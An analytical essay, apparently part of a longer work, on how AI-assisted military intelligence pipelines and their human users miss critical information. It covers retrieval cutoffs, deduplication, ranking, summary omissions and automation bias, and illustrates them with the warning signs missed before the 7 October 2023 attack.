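Israel's signals-intelligence agency, Unit 8200, has had trouble using language models to process Arabic dialects and slang. According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, the army decided to build its own model because existing ones could process only standard Arabic. Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* reports that the unit's chatbot sometimes missed modern slang and once returned pictures of pipes instead of weapons. Officers who specialised in dialects had to refine it. Israelis have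 also argued over replacing Arabic-speaking listeners with speech-to-text software.

Translation errors are harder to notice because the English usually reads well. *LQM* (2026) notes that literal translations from Arabic often keep the meaning of the words but lose what the speaker meant. For languages with little training data, the output can be unrelated to the source. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found that models often invented text when they translated from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages. Some of the invented text stayed on topic, so a reader who didn't know the language would have had little reason to doubt it. Users may also trust the software too much. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) describes a belief among people who might use AI in emergencies that machine translation is more objective than a human interpreter.

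Small translation errors can have large effects on tagging. If the translation renders Abu Samir's store as a "shop", the tagging software will probably not link the call to the warehouse in the database, and an analyst searching by location will not find the call.

### Near-copies with one new word

Intelligence archives contain many copies of the same report, so software often removes near-duplicates. One common method divides the number of words two texts share by the number of different words in both together. Suppose these two reports arrive three days apart:

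- "Warehouse at grid 4417, north gate guarded, two trucks in yard, no civilians seen."
- "Warehouse at grid 4417, north gate guarded, two trucks in yard, many civilians seen."

The two reports share 13 of the 15 distinct words they contain between them, a similarity of 0.87. If the limit is 0.85, the software treats them as copies and keeps only one, often the older one. Longer reports are more at risk. If two 100-word reports differ in a single word and neither repeats a word, their similarity is 99/101, or 0.98.

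Software that removes duplicate reports can delete one that differs from another by a single important fact. Military reports are especially vulnerable to this error because they follow fixed templates. Newer methods compare meaning instead of exact words, but they can also give a high similarity score to two sentences about the same place that disagree on one fact. A safer rule would compare dates, numbers and negations separately before deleting anything.

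### The report in 23rd place

Analysts can now put questions to an archive in plain language. The archive is usually too large to give to a language model whole, so a search step first selects some passages. The software turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same with the question, q, and compares it with each passage, d, by cosine similarity:

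similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The software then gives the language model the k passages with the highest similarity, a rule known as top-k.

Suppose an analyst asks what military activity there is at the warehouse, and k is 20.

| Rank | Passage | Similarity | Passed to the model? |
|---:|---|---:|---|
| 1 | Trucks unload crates at the warehouse | 0.84 | Yes |
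| 2 | Armed guards at the warehouse gate | 0.82 | Yes |
| … | 17 more about trucks and guards | … | Yes |
| 20 | Fuel truck parked beside the warehouse | 0.67 | Yes |
| 21 | Convoy passes the warehouse at night | 0.66 | No |
| 22 | Two trucks leave the warehouse yard | 0.65 | No |
| 23 | Washing lines in warehouse yard, people may be living there | 0.64 | No |

The model's answer may describe all 20 passages correctly and still leave the analyst more confident that the building is military. The search left out the most important passage because it is about washing lines, which have little to do with military activity. A tester who counted all 23 passages as relevant would still find a respectable recall of 87%, since the search returned 20 of them.

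Raising k to 25 would include the remark today, but five new truck reports tomorrow would push it down to 28th. If eight of the 22 passages above the remark are near-copies of one report, removing seven of them would raise it to 16th. If the analyst thought to ask about residents, the remark would probably rank near the top.

Software usually splits long reports into short passages before it computes the embeddings, which can make the problem worse by separating a detail from the name of the place it describes. If the analyst had written only "washing lines in the yard", three paragraphs after naming the warehouse, the name and the detail could have ended up in separate passages. The passage about washing lines would then not have matched any question about the building.

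### Ranking by what the commander asked for

Military staffs formally state which information matters in the commander's critical information requirements. The U.S. Army's *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making* quotes Army doctrine that ties each requirement to one commander, one operation and one situation. Because the requirements are linked to decisions, they give a ranker a better guide to significance than a report's similarity to a question.

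*Application of Artificial Intelligence for Dynamic Military Information Prioritization* (Riley, Whalen and Zlatkin, 2022) presents such a ranker, designed for small, mobile command posts with weak networks. Simple rules first tag each message with facts such as its sender and location, and a language model called BART estimates the probability that each topic on a list applies. The system tags the message with every topic whose probability is above 0.65. It then counts the topics that the message shares with each requirement, multiplies each count by the priority the commander gave that requirement, and adds up the results. Finally, a queue determines which messages to send.

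Their example has three requirements: combat within the town limits (priority 5), a friendly helicopter entering the town (priority 2), and American or friendly casualties (priority 5). A message about sniper fire on US troops in the town gets the tags combat, casualty and within town. It shares two topics with the requirement about combat and one with each of the others, so its score is

5 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 17

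Under the same requirements, a perfect transcript of the call about the families would score 0 if the warehouse were just outside the town limits, because no requirement mentions civilians. If the warehouse were inside the limits, the call would score 7, and so would a message about a burst water pipe in the town. Riley and colleagues' sample message, about a non-combatant in a minefield, also matches none of the three requirements. BART also wrongly tagged that message with "injury", and if that tag counts as a casualty, the error gives the message a score of 5.

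A competent staff would probably add a requirement about civilians near targets, but it can't list everything. The US Army's term for what the list leaves out is "exceptional information", which Honorato and McConnell, in *Timely & Effective Decisions in Complex Environments*, explain is data that would have answered a critical requirement if somebody had foreseen the need for it. One of their examples, which no staff would have listed in advance, is the copy of General Lee's orders that Union soldiers found in 1862, during the American Civil War. Requirements also go out of date. In one exercise that the Army's article describes, a division assessed the operation every day but did not deliberately revisit its planning assumptions, and its staff struggled at first to write new requirements when it had to.

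Language models may reduce this problem by looking for gaps in the available information. iHLS's *When AI Starts Making Faster Battlefield Decisions Than Humans*, a second-hand account in the trade press, describes a command-support system that, in simulations, detected that enemy units were missing and recommended reconnaissance. However, officers already know to look for this kind of gap.

The queue in Riley and colleagues' design adds another way to lose a message. It selects messages to maximise the total of

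P × p × (1 − k)

where P is the chance that a message gets through, p is its priority, and k (a different k from the one in top-k) is 1 if the recipient already knows about the event and 0 if not. The queue also limits how many messages each person receives, which is a review budget. Setting k to 1 avoids repetition, but if the system treats the new report from the warehouse as the same event as the old one, its value falls to zero whatever its priority.

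### What 94% accuracy leaves out

In their abstract, Riley and colleagues report 94% accuracy on simulated battlefield data. That figure is for the topic tags, which they tested on synthetic messages vetted by an expert. They give no accuracy figure for the order of the messages.

They do report a precision of 78% and a recall of 89% for the tags. If these figures cover every decision about whether a topic applied to a message, then 1,000 such decisions would look roughly like this:

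| | Topic applies | Topic does not apply | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model added the tag | 148 | 42 | 190 |
| Model did not add the tag | 18 | 792 | 810 |
| Total | 166 | 834 | 1,000 |

A model that never added a tag would be about 83% accurate, so 94% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The model also missed 11% of the tags that applied. These figures give a missing "civilian" tag the same weight as a missing "sensor" tag, though only the "civilian" tag might stop a strike.

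The same problem would remain even if the 94% did measure accuracy in assigning priorities. Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages are vital. A system that put all 10 in the low-priority group and misplaced 50 others would be 94% accurate, as would a system that placed the 10 correctly and misplaced 60 routine messages. To tell the two systems apart, a tester needs to know where each one placed the vital messages.

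BART is small and old by 2026 standards, and a current model would probably tag messages more accurately. But if the requirements don't mention civilians, the call about the families would still score 0.

### Learning from what analysts opened

A ranker can also learn from analysts' past behaviour, with reports they opened labelled as relevant and reports they ignored labelled as irrelevant. These labels are easy to collect because the computer already records what people open, but they train the system to predict which reports analysts will open rather than which ones are significant.

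Suppose reports from image analysts and reports from village liaison officers are equally likely to matter. The analysts who receive them have opened 60% of the image reports but only 6% of the liaison reports, perhaps because the liaison reports arrive at night in an awkward format. A ranker that accurately predicts which reports will be opened will give the average liaison report a tenth of the average image report's score. Liaison reports then appear lower in the list, analysts open even fewer of them, and retraining on the lower rate reduces their scores further.

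Past choices do contain real expertise. In a medical study, *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) built a tool to find important facts missing from AI-written hospital summaries. They trained it on 5,000 admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes doctors had included in their own summaries. In a blinded review of 25 cases, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions found by the tool per summary, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline that asked GPT-5-mini to judge importance. But if doctors habitually left out some kind of fact, the tool would learn to give such facts low scores and would be unlikely to flag their absence. Lin and colleagues also cite earlier work, closer to the military case, that used hospital computer logs and treated the notes a doctor had opened as the ones worth reading.

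User corrections fix only part of this problem. In Riley and colleagues' design, a commander who disagrees with a message's priority can say so, and the system retrains in a fraction of a second. But the commander can't correct the priority of a message the system withheld, so the staff would also have to sample the withheld messages.

### What summaries leave out

Some of the best recent measurements of omissions come from hospitals, because doctors can compare a summary with the full record. Lin and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation of 147 AI-written summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements. They also cite a study of GPT-4, now an old model, published in 2025. It found omissions in 47% of emergency-department summaries and invented statements in 42%. Their own figure of 5.6 confirmed omissions per summary is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Reviewers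 saw only ten candidate omissions from each tool for each summary, so the true number may be higher.

The tasks and the definitions of an omission differ too much for these numbers to show a trend. Still, omissions appear to be the more common kind of error, and a reader who checks every sentence of a summary against its source may miss them. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no words in the summary to inspect. They tried to detect omissions by altering a fact in the source and measuring how strongly the summary depended on that fact. After they allowed for harmless rewording, the method scored only 0.59 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

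Lin and colleagues' tool did better at finding omissions that doctors cared about, but it also has a top-k limit, checking only the 100 highest-scoring sentences for each patient. Their test set averaged about 600 sentences per patient, of which about 220 had some connection with what the doctor wrote. More than half of those connected sentences therefore go unchecked, although many repeat the same facts.

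### The middle and the end of a long input

An item's position can affect whether a model uses it. *Lost in the Middle* (2024), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, found that language models at the time made best use of information near the beginning or end of a long input and often overlooked information in the middle. Later models are much better at finding a single fact in a long text when the question asks for it, but picking up an analyst's aside that no question mentions is harder.

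The software around a model can create a position effect that improving the model will not remove. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes a system that limits the size of each search result before the model receives it and drops older parts of the conversation. If the software cuts long reports at the end, it will remove the line about the washing and keep the road traffic.

### Summaries of summaries

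Some systems use several language-model agents in sequence and give each one only a short summary from the agent before it. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu (2026) measured what is lost in these handoffs, using 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one version, a single agent played a game eight times and kept its full history. In the other, eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters, which is enough space to state all the rules.

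All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. The strongest model, gpt-6-astra, lost 19% of what the single agent had gained from its history, gpt-6.1-sol lost 26%, and the other four lost between 30% and 48%. Stronger models therefore lost less on the whole, but the two strongest lost most on the games that weaker models could hardly learn at all. Liu concludes that a stronger model moves the loss to harder problems.

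Liu then let each agent read the complete record of the earlier games before it wrote its 300-character note. On the ten games where each model had lost most, this recovered 82% of the loss for gpt-6-astra and 70% for gpt-6.1-sol, so most of their loss came from summarising summaries. For a weaker model, gpt-5.6-terra, it recovered only 40%. Telling the agents to record their evidence, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, made little difference.

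In gpt-6.1-sol's chains, 89% of the facts that were right in one note were still right in the next. If each rewrite independently had an 89% chance of keeping a fact right, and no later agent could rediscover it once lost, the fact would have a 56% chance of surviving five rewrites. The agents in the games could sometimes rediscover a lost fact by playing, but an agent that sees only another agent's summary of the traffic report has no way to recover one.

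Liu does not claim that losses of this size carry over to real work, and a sentence about washing lines is easier to pass on than a hidden rule. But an agent that doesn't know about the planned strike has no particular reason to use a fifth of a 300-character note to mention washing lines.

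## How can a warning be lost when its parts are judged one by one?

Sometimes people read every report, but the warning still fails because nobody puts the reports together. Fusing them into one judgement should prevent this, but software and staff are prone to two opposite errors when they do it. They may score weak signs separately, so that none looks important, or count one piece of evidence several times, so that it looks stronger than it is.

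### Five weak signs

Suppose an army watches a hostile border where the odds of an attack on any given night are 1 to 1,000. One evening its sensors pick up a sign, such as unusual radio traffic, that is four times as probable when an attack is coming as when it is not. This factor of four is the sign's likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by it:

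new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds rise to 4 to 1,000, a probability of 4/1,004, or about 0.4%. Few duty officers would alert a general at that probability. But suppose four more signs appear, each with the same ratio, and all five are independent, so that someone who already knew whether an attack was coming would learn nothing about one sign from seeing another. The ratios then multiply, and the odds rise quickly.

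| Signs seen | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 to 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 16 to 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 64 to 1,000 | 6% |
| 4 | 256 to 1,000 | 20% |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1,000 | 51% |

If the army's software scores each report on its own and shows only those that imply at least a 5% chance of an attack, it will show none of the five. Software that applied the same threshold to their combined probability would raise an alert at the third report. Lowering the threshold for single reports would not help much, because if each kind of sign appears on one ordinary night in five, an army that tracks 100 kinds will see about 20 of them on such a night.

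A fair total also includes the signs that did not appear. If a sign appears on 80% of nights before an attack and 20% of other nights, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 20/80, or 1/4. If an army tracks ten such signs and sees only five, the five absent signs cancel the five present ones, and the odds of an attack return to 1 to 1,000.

### Signs with a common cause

The figure of 51% depends heavily on independence. In practice a single event, such as a military drill, can produce several signs at once.

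Suppose again that each sign appears on 80% of nights before an attack and 20% of other nights. This time, the enemy holds a drill on one in ten of those other nights, and each sign appears on 80% of drill nights too. On nights with neither a drill nor an attack, each sign appears about 13% of the time, which keeps the average at 20%. Each sign on its own therefore still has a likelihood ratio of 4.

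Before an attack, all five appear together with a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%. On other nights, the probability is

0.1 × 0.8⁵ + 0.9 × 0.133⁵ ≈ 3.3%

and nearly all of it comes from the drills. The five signs together have a likelihood ratio of about 10 instead of 1,024, and the probability of an attack is only 1%. If drills took place on one night in 100, it would be about 8%.

An officer who says "we have seen this before" may therefore be right to stay calm, but only if the same signs have appeared together. If each has appeared only separately, on harmless nights, the combination can still be strong evidence of an attack. Under the threshold rule, even a 1% chance of attack justifies an alert if missing an attack is more than 99 times as bad as a needless alert.

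### One record counted three times

Double counting makes a weak case look strong. Take the hypothetical warehouse that a military database lists as an ammunition store. Suppose the odds that it is a store with no civilians inside are 1 to 5 before anyone consults the database. The database entry is five times as likely if the warehouse is such a store as if it is not, so the odds become 5 to 5, a probability of 50%.

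Now suppose a target list, a map layer and a daily summary all copy the entry. An analyst or a program finds that the three products agree and treats them as three independent confirmations:

(1/5) × 5 × 5 × 5 = 25

Odds of 25 to 1 are a probability of 96%, though nobody has learned anything new. In the first section's example, destroying the store was worth 10 units and hitting families was a loss of 100, so a strike was worthwhile only above a probability of 100/110, or 91%. Counting the entry three times is enough to make a strike that was clearly not worthwhile seem worthwhile.

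Counting the entry three times also reduces the effect of later evidence. Suppose a blurred new image shows shapes that might be tents, and such an image is half as likely if the building is a store with no civilians as it is otherwise. If the entry is counted once, the image lowers the probability that the building is such a store from 50% to 33%. If the entry is counted three times, the probability falls only from 96% to 93%, and the strike still looks worthwhile. If the entry is out of date, as one appears to have been before the strike on the school in Minab, all three copies repeat the same outdated information.

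The remedy is to track where each claim came from and count each origin once, which is impossible if reports leave that information out. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, describes such a gap in the Israeli army. Analysts could look up the basis for a finding, but the reports for senior commanders did not show whether it came from an algorithm or from human sources. One former official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports knew. Analysts normally had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, but a commander can't check from such a report that the sources were independent. The investigation does not describe a case of double counting.

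### The night before 7 October 2023

At 6:29 a.m. on 7 October 2023, Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, began a mass attack on southern Israel. Its fighters killed more than 1,200 people, most of them civilians, and kidnapped 251. Israeli intelligence had received at least five warning signs during the night. Officials kept most of them secret until 4 November 2026, when they cleared the details that Fabian reported in *IDF identified Deif, other top Hamas commanders entering tunnels*. The table's explanations come mainly from the army's own investigation, described in Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, and from Ynet's *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals*.

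| Sign | How officials explained it at the time |
|---|---|
| Dozens of SIM cards, many of them Israeli, came on in Gaza | Hamas had done this before, in drills |
| The emergency command post of Mohammed Deif, head of Hamas's military wing, came into use | Hamas feared an Israeli assassination; perhaps only an aide had gone in |
| Other senior commanders moved underground | The same fear of assassination |
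| Fighters took tarpaulins off rocket-launching shafts | Similar things had happened before |
| Anti-tank missile units moved and made preparations | Similar things had happened before |

The first sign came at about 9 p.m., when the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, saw Israeli SIM cards being activated and told military intelligence. Fighters would need these cards to communicate reliably inside Israel. Officers discussed the activations until 11:30 and noted that similar activity occurred every few weeks. According to an investigation by the journalist Avi Issacharoff, which the news site El Balad summarised in November 2026, about 20 cards had also been activated the day before. Around midnight the number reached about 45 and the cards began to contact one another, which was unusual compared with earlier activations.

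At about the same time, the army learned that Deif's command post was in use. It diverted a drone from the West Bank but still could not tell who was inside. Some Shin Bet officials thought this might be a chance to kill Deif, who was in fact there.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Timeline probes October 6, hours leading up to October 7 massacre*, the head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, and the command's intelligence chief considered three explanations for the SIM cards: a vaguely defined minor attack, a drill, and an incursion at a few points by dozens of fighters at most. They planned a fuller assessment for 10 a.m. and later moved it up to 3 a.m.

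Officers did notice that the signs were accumulating. Fabian reports that this led them to run numerous checks during the night, dismissing some signs and leaving others open. But a sign with a plausible innocent explanation is still some evidence. A likelihood ratio of 4 already allows for innocent explanations, since it assumes that the sign also appears on ordinary nights. An officer who sets the sign aside after finding such an explanation is in effect lowering its ratio to 1, and can do the same with each sign that follows.

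Some of the evidence that night was reassuring. The Nukhba, Hamas's elite force, seemed to be keeping to its routine, and the border was unusually quiet after a summer of Friday riots. One duty intelligence officer told investigators there had been nothing to put in the daily report. A correct total would have included these observations too. Nobody has published likelihood ratios for that night, so the 51% in the invented example is not an estimate of what the officers should have believed.

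The commanders took small precautions. They asked for two drones and recalled brigade commanders, but not battalion commanders, from leave, and the Shin Bet sent a team of about a dozen to the border. The commanders worried that visible movements would reveal to Hamas how Israel had detected its preparations. This made a false alarm seem more harmful, so they would have needed to think an attack more likely before acting. The army's investigators later concluded that the army could have improved readiness without exposing its sources.

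### Drills that may not have been drills

The main argument for staying calm was that earlier SIM activations had not led to an attack. JNS's *How Israel's brightest minds failed to sound the alarm* mentions one at Passover 2022, which officials took for a drill because no attack followed.

The Jerusalem Post reports that documents and prisoners captured during the war revealed that Hamas had come close to a mass invasion three times, in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. JNS's *IDF: Hamas used emojis as code for launching Oct. 7 assault* reports that Hamas sent the same emoji sequence before failed attacks in September 2022 and April 2023 as it did in October 2023, when the emojis were apparently an instruction to fighters to switch to Israeli SIM cards. The dates in the two accounts don't quite match, but some of the activations that officers remembered as drills were probably preparations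 for attacks that Hamas called off.

If intelligence had recorded six activations and no attack had followed any of them, the sign would look harmless. But if three of the six were cancelled attacks, half of the activations marked a real intention to attack. The record would include all six events but mislabel three of them, and a model trained on it would learn the same mistake as the officers.

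Israeli intelligence warned of danger in April 2023. When Hamas did not attack, the army treated the warning as a false alarm and a waste of resources, which made the next warning easier to dismiss.

### An alarm that was not working

That night seemed calm partly because some equipment was not collecting anything. At about 11:22 p.m., officers in the signals agency Unit 8200 found that a system meant to give early signs of a large Hamas operation was down, according to El Balad. The base had no technician available that Friday night. The one on call did not set out until 3:15 a.m. and arrived after 5, and the system came back at 5:30, an hour before the attack. Only some senior officers knew about the fault.

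Suppose a working system would raise an alarm on 80% of nights before an attack and hardly ever on other nights. Its silence then has a likelihood ratio of about 1/5. An officer who had reached 51% from the five signs and believed the system was working would lower the estimate to 17%. But if the system is broken, its silence has a ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output or silence instead of checking for oneself, makes officers more likely to treat a broken system's silence as evidence against an attack.

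Unit 8200 had also stopped monitoring Hamas's field operatives well before the war. The Cipher Brief reports that it had stopped collecting intelligence on Gaza at night and at weekends, and the attack came early on a Saturday. So seeing little activity among ordinary fighters was weak evidence that they were staying at home.

### Who saw which parts

Nobody had all the signs in one place that night. El Balad's summary describes a report that Ayman Siam, the head of Hamas's rocket forces, had gone into emergency mode at about 2 a.m. The duty intelligence officer at Southern Command had asked to be told directly about any change in Siam's status. Instead, the report went by internal email to the Gaza Division's intelligence staff, and nobody opened it at the time.

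A summary did reach the prime minister's office. Avi Gil, then Benjamin Netanyahu's military secretary, has said it arrived at 3:55 a.m. in an office that receives thousands of documents a day. Berman reports in *Netanyahu's ex-military secretary lays out intel received in hours before Oct. 7* that it used the terms "routine" and "not unusual" several times. Gil's intelligence officer read it and decided it could wait, so it was people who down-ranked the information, through the wording of a message.

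Double counting may have added to the reassurance. A Shin Bet summary quoted by JNS relied partly on the Gaza Division and Southern Command's view that Hamas had not changed its routine. Someone who read the same view in messages from several agencies could have mistaken it for several independent judgements, though no public evidence shows that anyone did.

Accounts differ on what a complete picture would have changed. Ynet quotes the investigators' conclusion that an alert would have been likely if one authority had seen everything. Fabian more cautiously reports that senior officers might have raised readiness for a small attack, but not for a war. His account fits the rest of the record better, since even the more pessimistic officers that night expected only a limited incursion.

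### Technology or a fixed belief?

Israelis disagree about how much of this failure to blame on technology. Roni Numa, a retired general, is investigating the army's handling of Hamas's invasion plan. In July 2026, he said he was shocked to find that "very serious people" in the units had believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture behind it, Israel National News reports.

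The Washington Post's investigation supports this criticism. By October 2023, 60% of Unit 8200's staff worked in engineering and technical jobs, twice as many as a decade earlier, and the unit had cut Arabic specialists. Its software also had trouble with code words. Hamas operatives often used the Arabic word for watermelon to mean a bomb, but the system could not separate those conversations from ones about fruit. Two former senior commanders told the Post that the focus on AI was a significant reason for the surprise, because junior analysts found it harder to warn senior commanders. Most of these sources are anonymous, and some may have lost out in the unit's reorganisation.

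Others blame the fixed belief that Hamas was deterred more than any technical cause. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) points out that Israel had obtained Hamas's 40-page invasion plan, which it called Jericho Wall, more than a year before the attack. In July 2022 the Gaza Division's intelligence officer briefed senior leaders on the plan and described it as the gravest threat the army faced. Hanauer and Connell mainly blame leaders who refused to accept connections that analysts had already made, but also list over-reliance on technical collection as a cause. Rimer's opinion article *October 7 failure* also argues that the fault lay in how people used the technology.

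A fixed belief acts like very low prior odds. If an officer puts the odds of a mass invasion at 1 to 100,000 instead of 1 to 1,000, the same five independent signs raise the probability to only 1%. An officer who considers an invasion impossible has a prior of zero, which no number of signs will change.

Both sides can cite the case of V., a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200. In July 2023 V. reported that Hamas was training to seize Israeli villages and called it "preparation for the real thing." The Post describes an experienced analyst, apparently V., who could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time, and attributes this to the shift to technology. But in The Jerusalem Post's account, the main obstacle was a lieutenant colonel in the Gaza Division, outside Unit 8200, who considered a major invasion a fantasy and either did not pass the warnings up or did so late and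 vaguely. That account gives more support to the fixed belief as the explanation, since the officer had the warning and rejected it. The chief of staff honoured V. in October 2026, according to Israel National News' *IDF honors Unit 8200 officer who warned before Oct. 7* (2026).

Some of the technology worked well that night. The SIM cards appeared on the Shin Bet's system as soon as Hamas switched them on. Yehoshua reports in *October 7 was not an accident* that Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 and led its adoption of AI, later said the army saw the signs but failed to respond. Sariel has an obvious interest in that view, but the published timeline largely supports it.

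No public finding shows that an algorithm down-ranked any of the five signs. People received them and explained them away, and the alert system was out of order, so it produced no score. Software may have discarded other useful intercepts earlier, but no published source confirms or rules this out.

The best argument against the technology concerns signs that Israel never collected. It and the argument about belief can both be true. At prior odds of 1 to 100,000, five independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, give a probability of 1%. Arabic speakers listening to Hamas's field radios might have supplied three more signs of the same strength, which would have raised the probability to about 40%.

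## Why do the people who use the output often fail to notice what is missing?

Analysts find a detector's false alarms during their normal work. They open an image, see a tractor where the software marked a launcher, and dismiss the alert. But this routine doesn't show them what the software missed. In the first section's invented example, the analysts saw all 430 false alarms and none of the 30 misses.

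This gives them a lopsided view of the system. After 430 false alarms, an analyst could reasonably conclude that the software flags too much and ask for a higher threshold, which would cause more misses. People usually discover a miss only through some other source, for instance when the launcher fires, and by then few will trace it back to an image nobody opened.

People also check less when a machine is checking for them. This automation bias can lead them to act on the machine's wrong advice (a commission error) or fail to act on something because the machine did not point it out (an omission error). Down-ranked items cause omission errors. For example, some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale data, so an entry without a flag would have looked safe to use.

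### Events the aid did not announce

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a direct test of omission errors in 1999. Skitka describes the method in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events. The experimenters told this group that the map and gauges were always right and that the aid was not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

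| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missed, of the 6 unannounced events | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct, of the 88 events the aid got right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aided students missed 41% of the unannounced events, while the unaided students missed 3% of the same events. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same figures for the published paper. The aided students followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauges beside them showed the correct information.

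The students missed events even though they underestimated the aid. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility tended to miss more events.

The aid still raised the students' total score by five events in 100. They got about 11 more events right where the aid was correct, and about 6 fewer right among the 12 where it was wrong. The aid helps overall if every event matters equally, but it does more harm than good if the events it gets wrong matter, on average, more than about 1.8 times as much as the others. That may well be true in war, because an enemy tends to hide its most valuable equipment best.

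Students in a simple simulator differ greatly from intelligence analysts, but experienced people make related errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which almost all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. They had five other indicators to check, and said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Skitka's team then tried several remedies on 144 more students. Some students worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction, some were told that they must check every instruction, and others received an explanation of both kinds of error and how to avoid them. None of this measurably reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6. The explanation did reduce commission errors, from 3.84 out of 6 with normal training to 2.59. It probably helped only with commission errors because people have a moment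 to stop and check when they receive a wrong instruction, but have no such prompt when the system fails to announce an event.

### Looking where the arrow points

An aid can also make people miss something by drawing their attention to something else nearby. *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) tested this with eight Army personnel and eight civilians, who searched virtual hills for tanks, soldiers and land mines. A simulated helmet display showed an arrow towards every tank and half of the mines, but never towards a soldier. The arrows drew the eye much as a yellow box in Maven draws it to a detection.

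In 10% of the trials, the scene also contained a nuclear device within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. No arrow pointed to the device, but it stood out from the background more than the other targets did, and participants knew that reporting it took priority. They found it 72% of the time when it was near a soldier and 53% of the time when it was near a tank with an arrow. Participants were more likely to miss the most important object in the scene when an arrow directed them close to it.

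Each trial ended as soon as the participant reported one target, so the arrow may have worked partly by leading people to the tank before they had looked around. An analyst who deals with the boxed truck and moves on to the next image similarly stops after one target. The exact size of the gap deserves little weight because the experiment was small and tanks differ from soldiers in more ways than having an arrow. In three later experiments, *Enhancing visual search performance* found that cues made searches more efficient, and found only a trend towards missing the uncued, higher-priority target.

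The arrows also helped participants, who found mines with an arrow much faster than mines without one and detected nearly all the mines of both kinds.

### When targets are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without an automated aid. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures made of overlapping photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. When tools were rare, people also gave up sooner on pictures without one. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) summarises the usual explanation, which is that people who rarely find a target stop searching earlier and want stronger evidence before they report one.

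People are most likely to miss the rarest kinds of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A new type of launcher could be hard for both the detector and the analysts to spot, because the detector has few training examples of it and the analysts hardly ever see one.

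This also affects the choice of threshold. In the second section's launcher example, one tile in 106 held a launcher in the low-threshold queue, compared with one in 15 in the much shorter high-threshold queue. If analysts miss 30% of the launchers in the long queue and 15% in the short one, they find about 67 of 95 in the long queue and about 60 of 70 in the short one. The lower threshold puts 25 more launchers in front of the analysts, but they find only seven more and do nine times the work. By the same logic, a good filter helps the analysts who review its output, because it raises the share of items worth finding.

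Researchers have struggled to remove the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven attempts by Wolfe and others. Making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down both failed. The only remedy that helped was adding bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. This remedy is related to seeding test items in a work queue. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no sign of the effect, even among novices, possibly because its medical search task was easier.

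### Aircraft, advice and cadets

Recent experiments on military tasks have mostly studied advice that people can see. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). Each person had ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds in each to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

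People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for people with a little more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it and grow more careful as they learn more.

The experiment's main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing between two options. Taking advice is often sensible for someone who is guessing. The results are therefore better evidence of who follows AI advice than of who relies on it too much.

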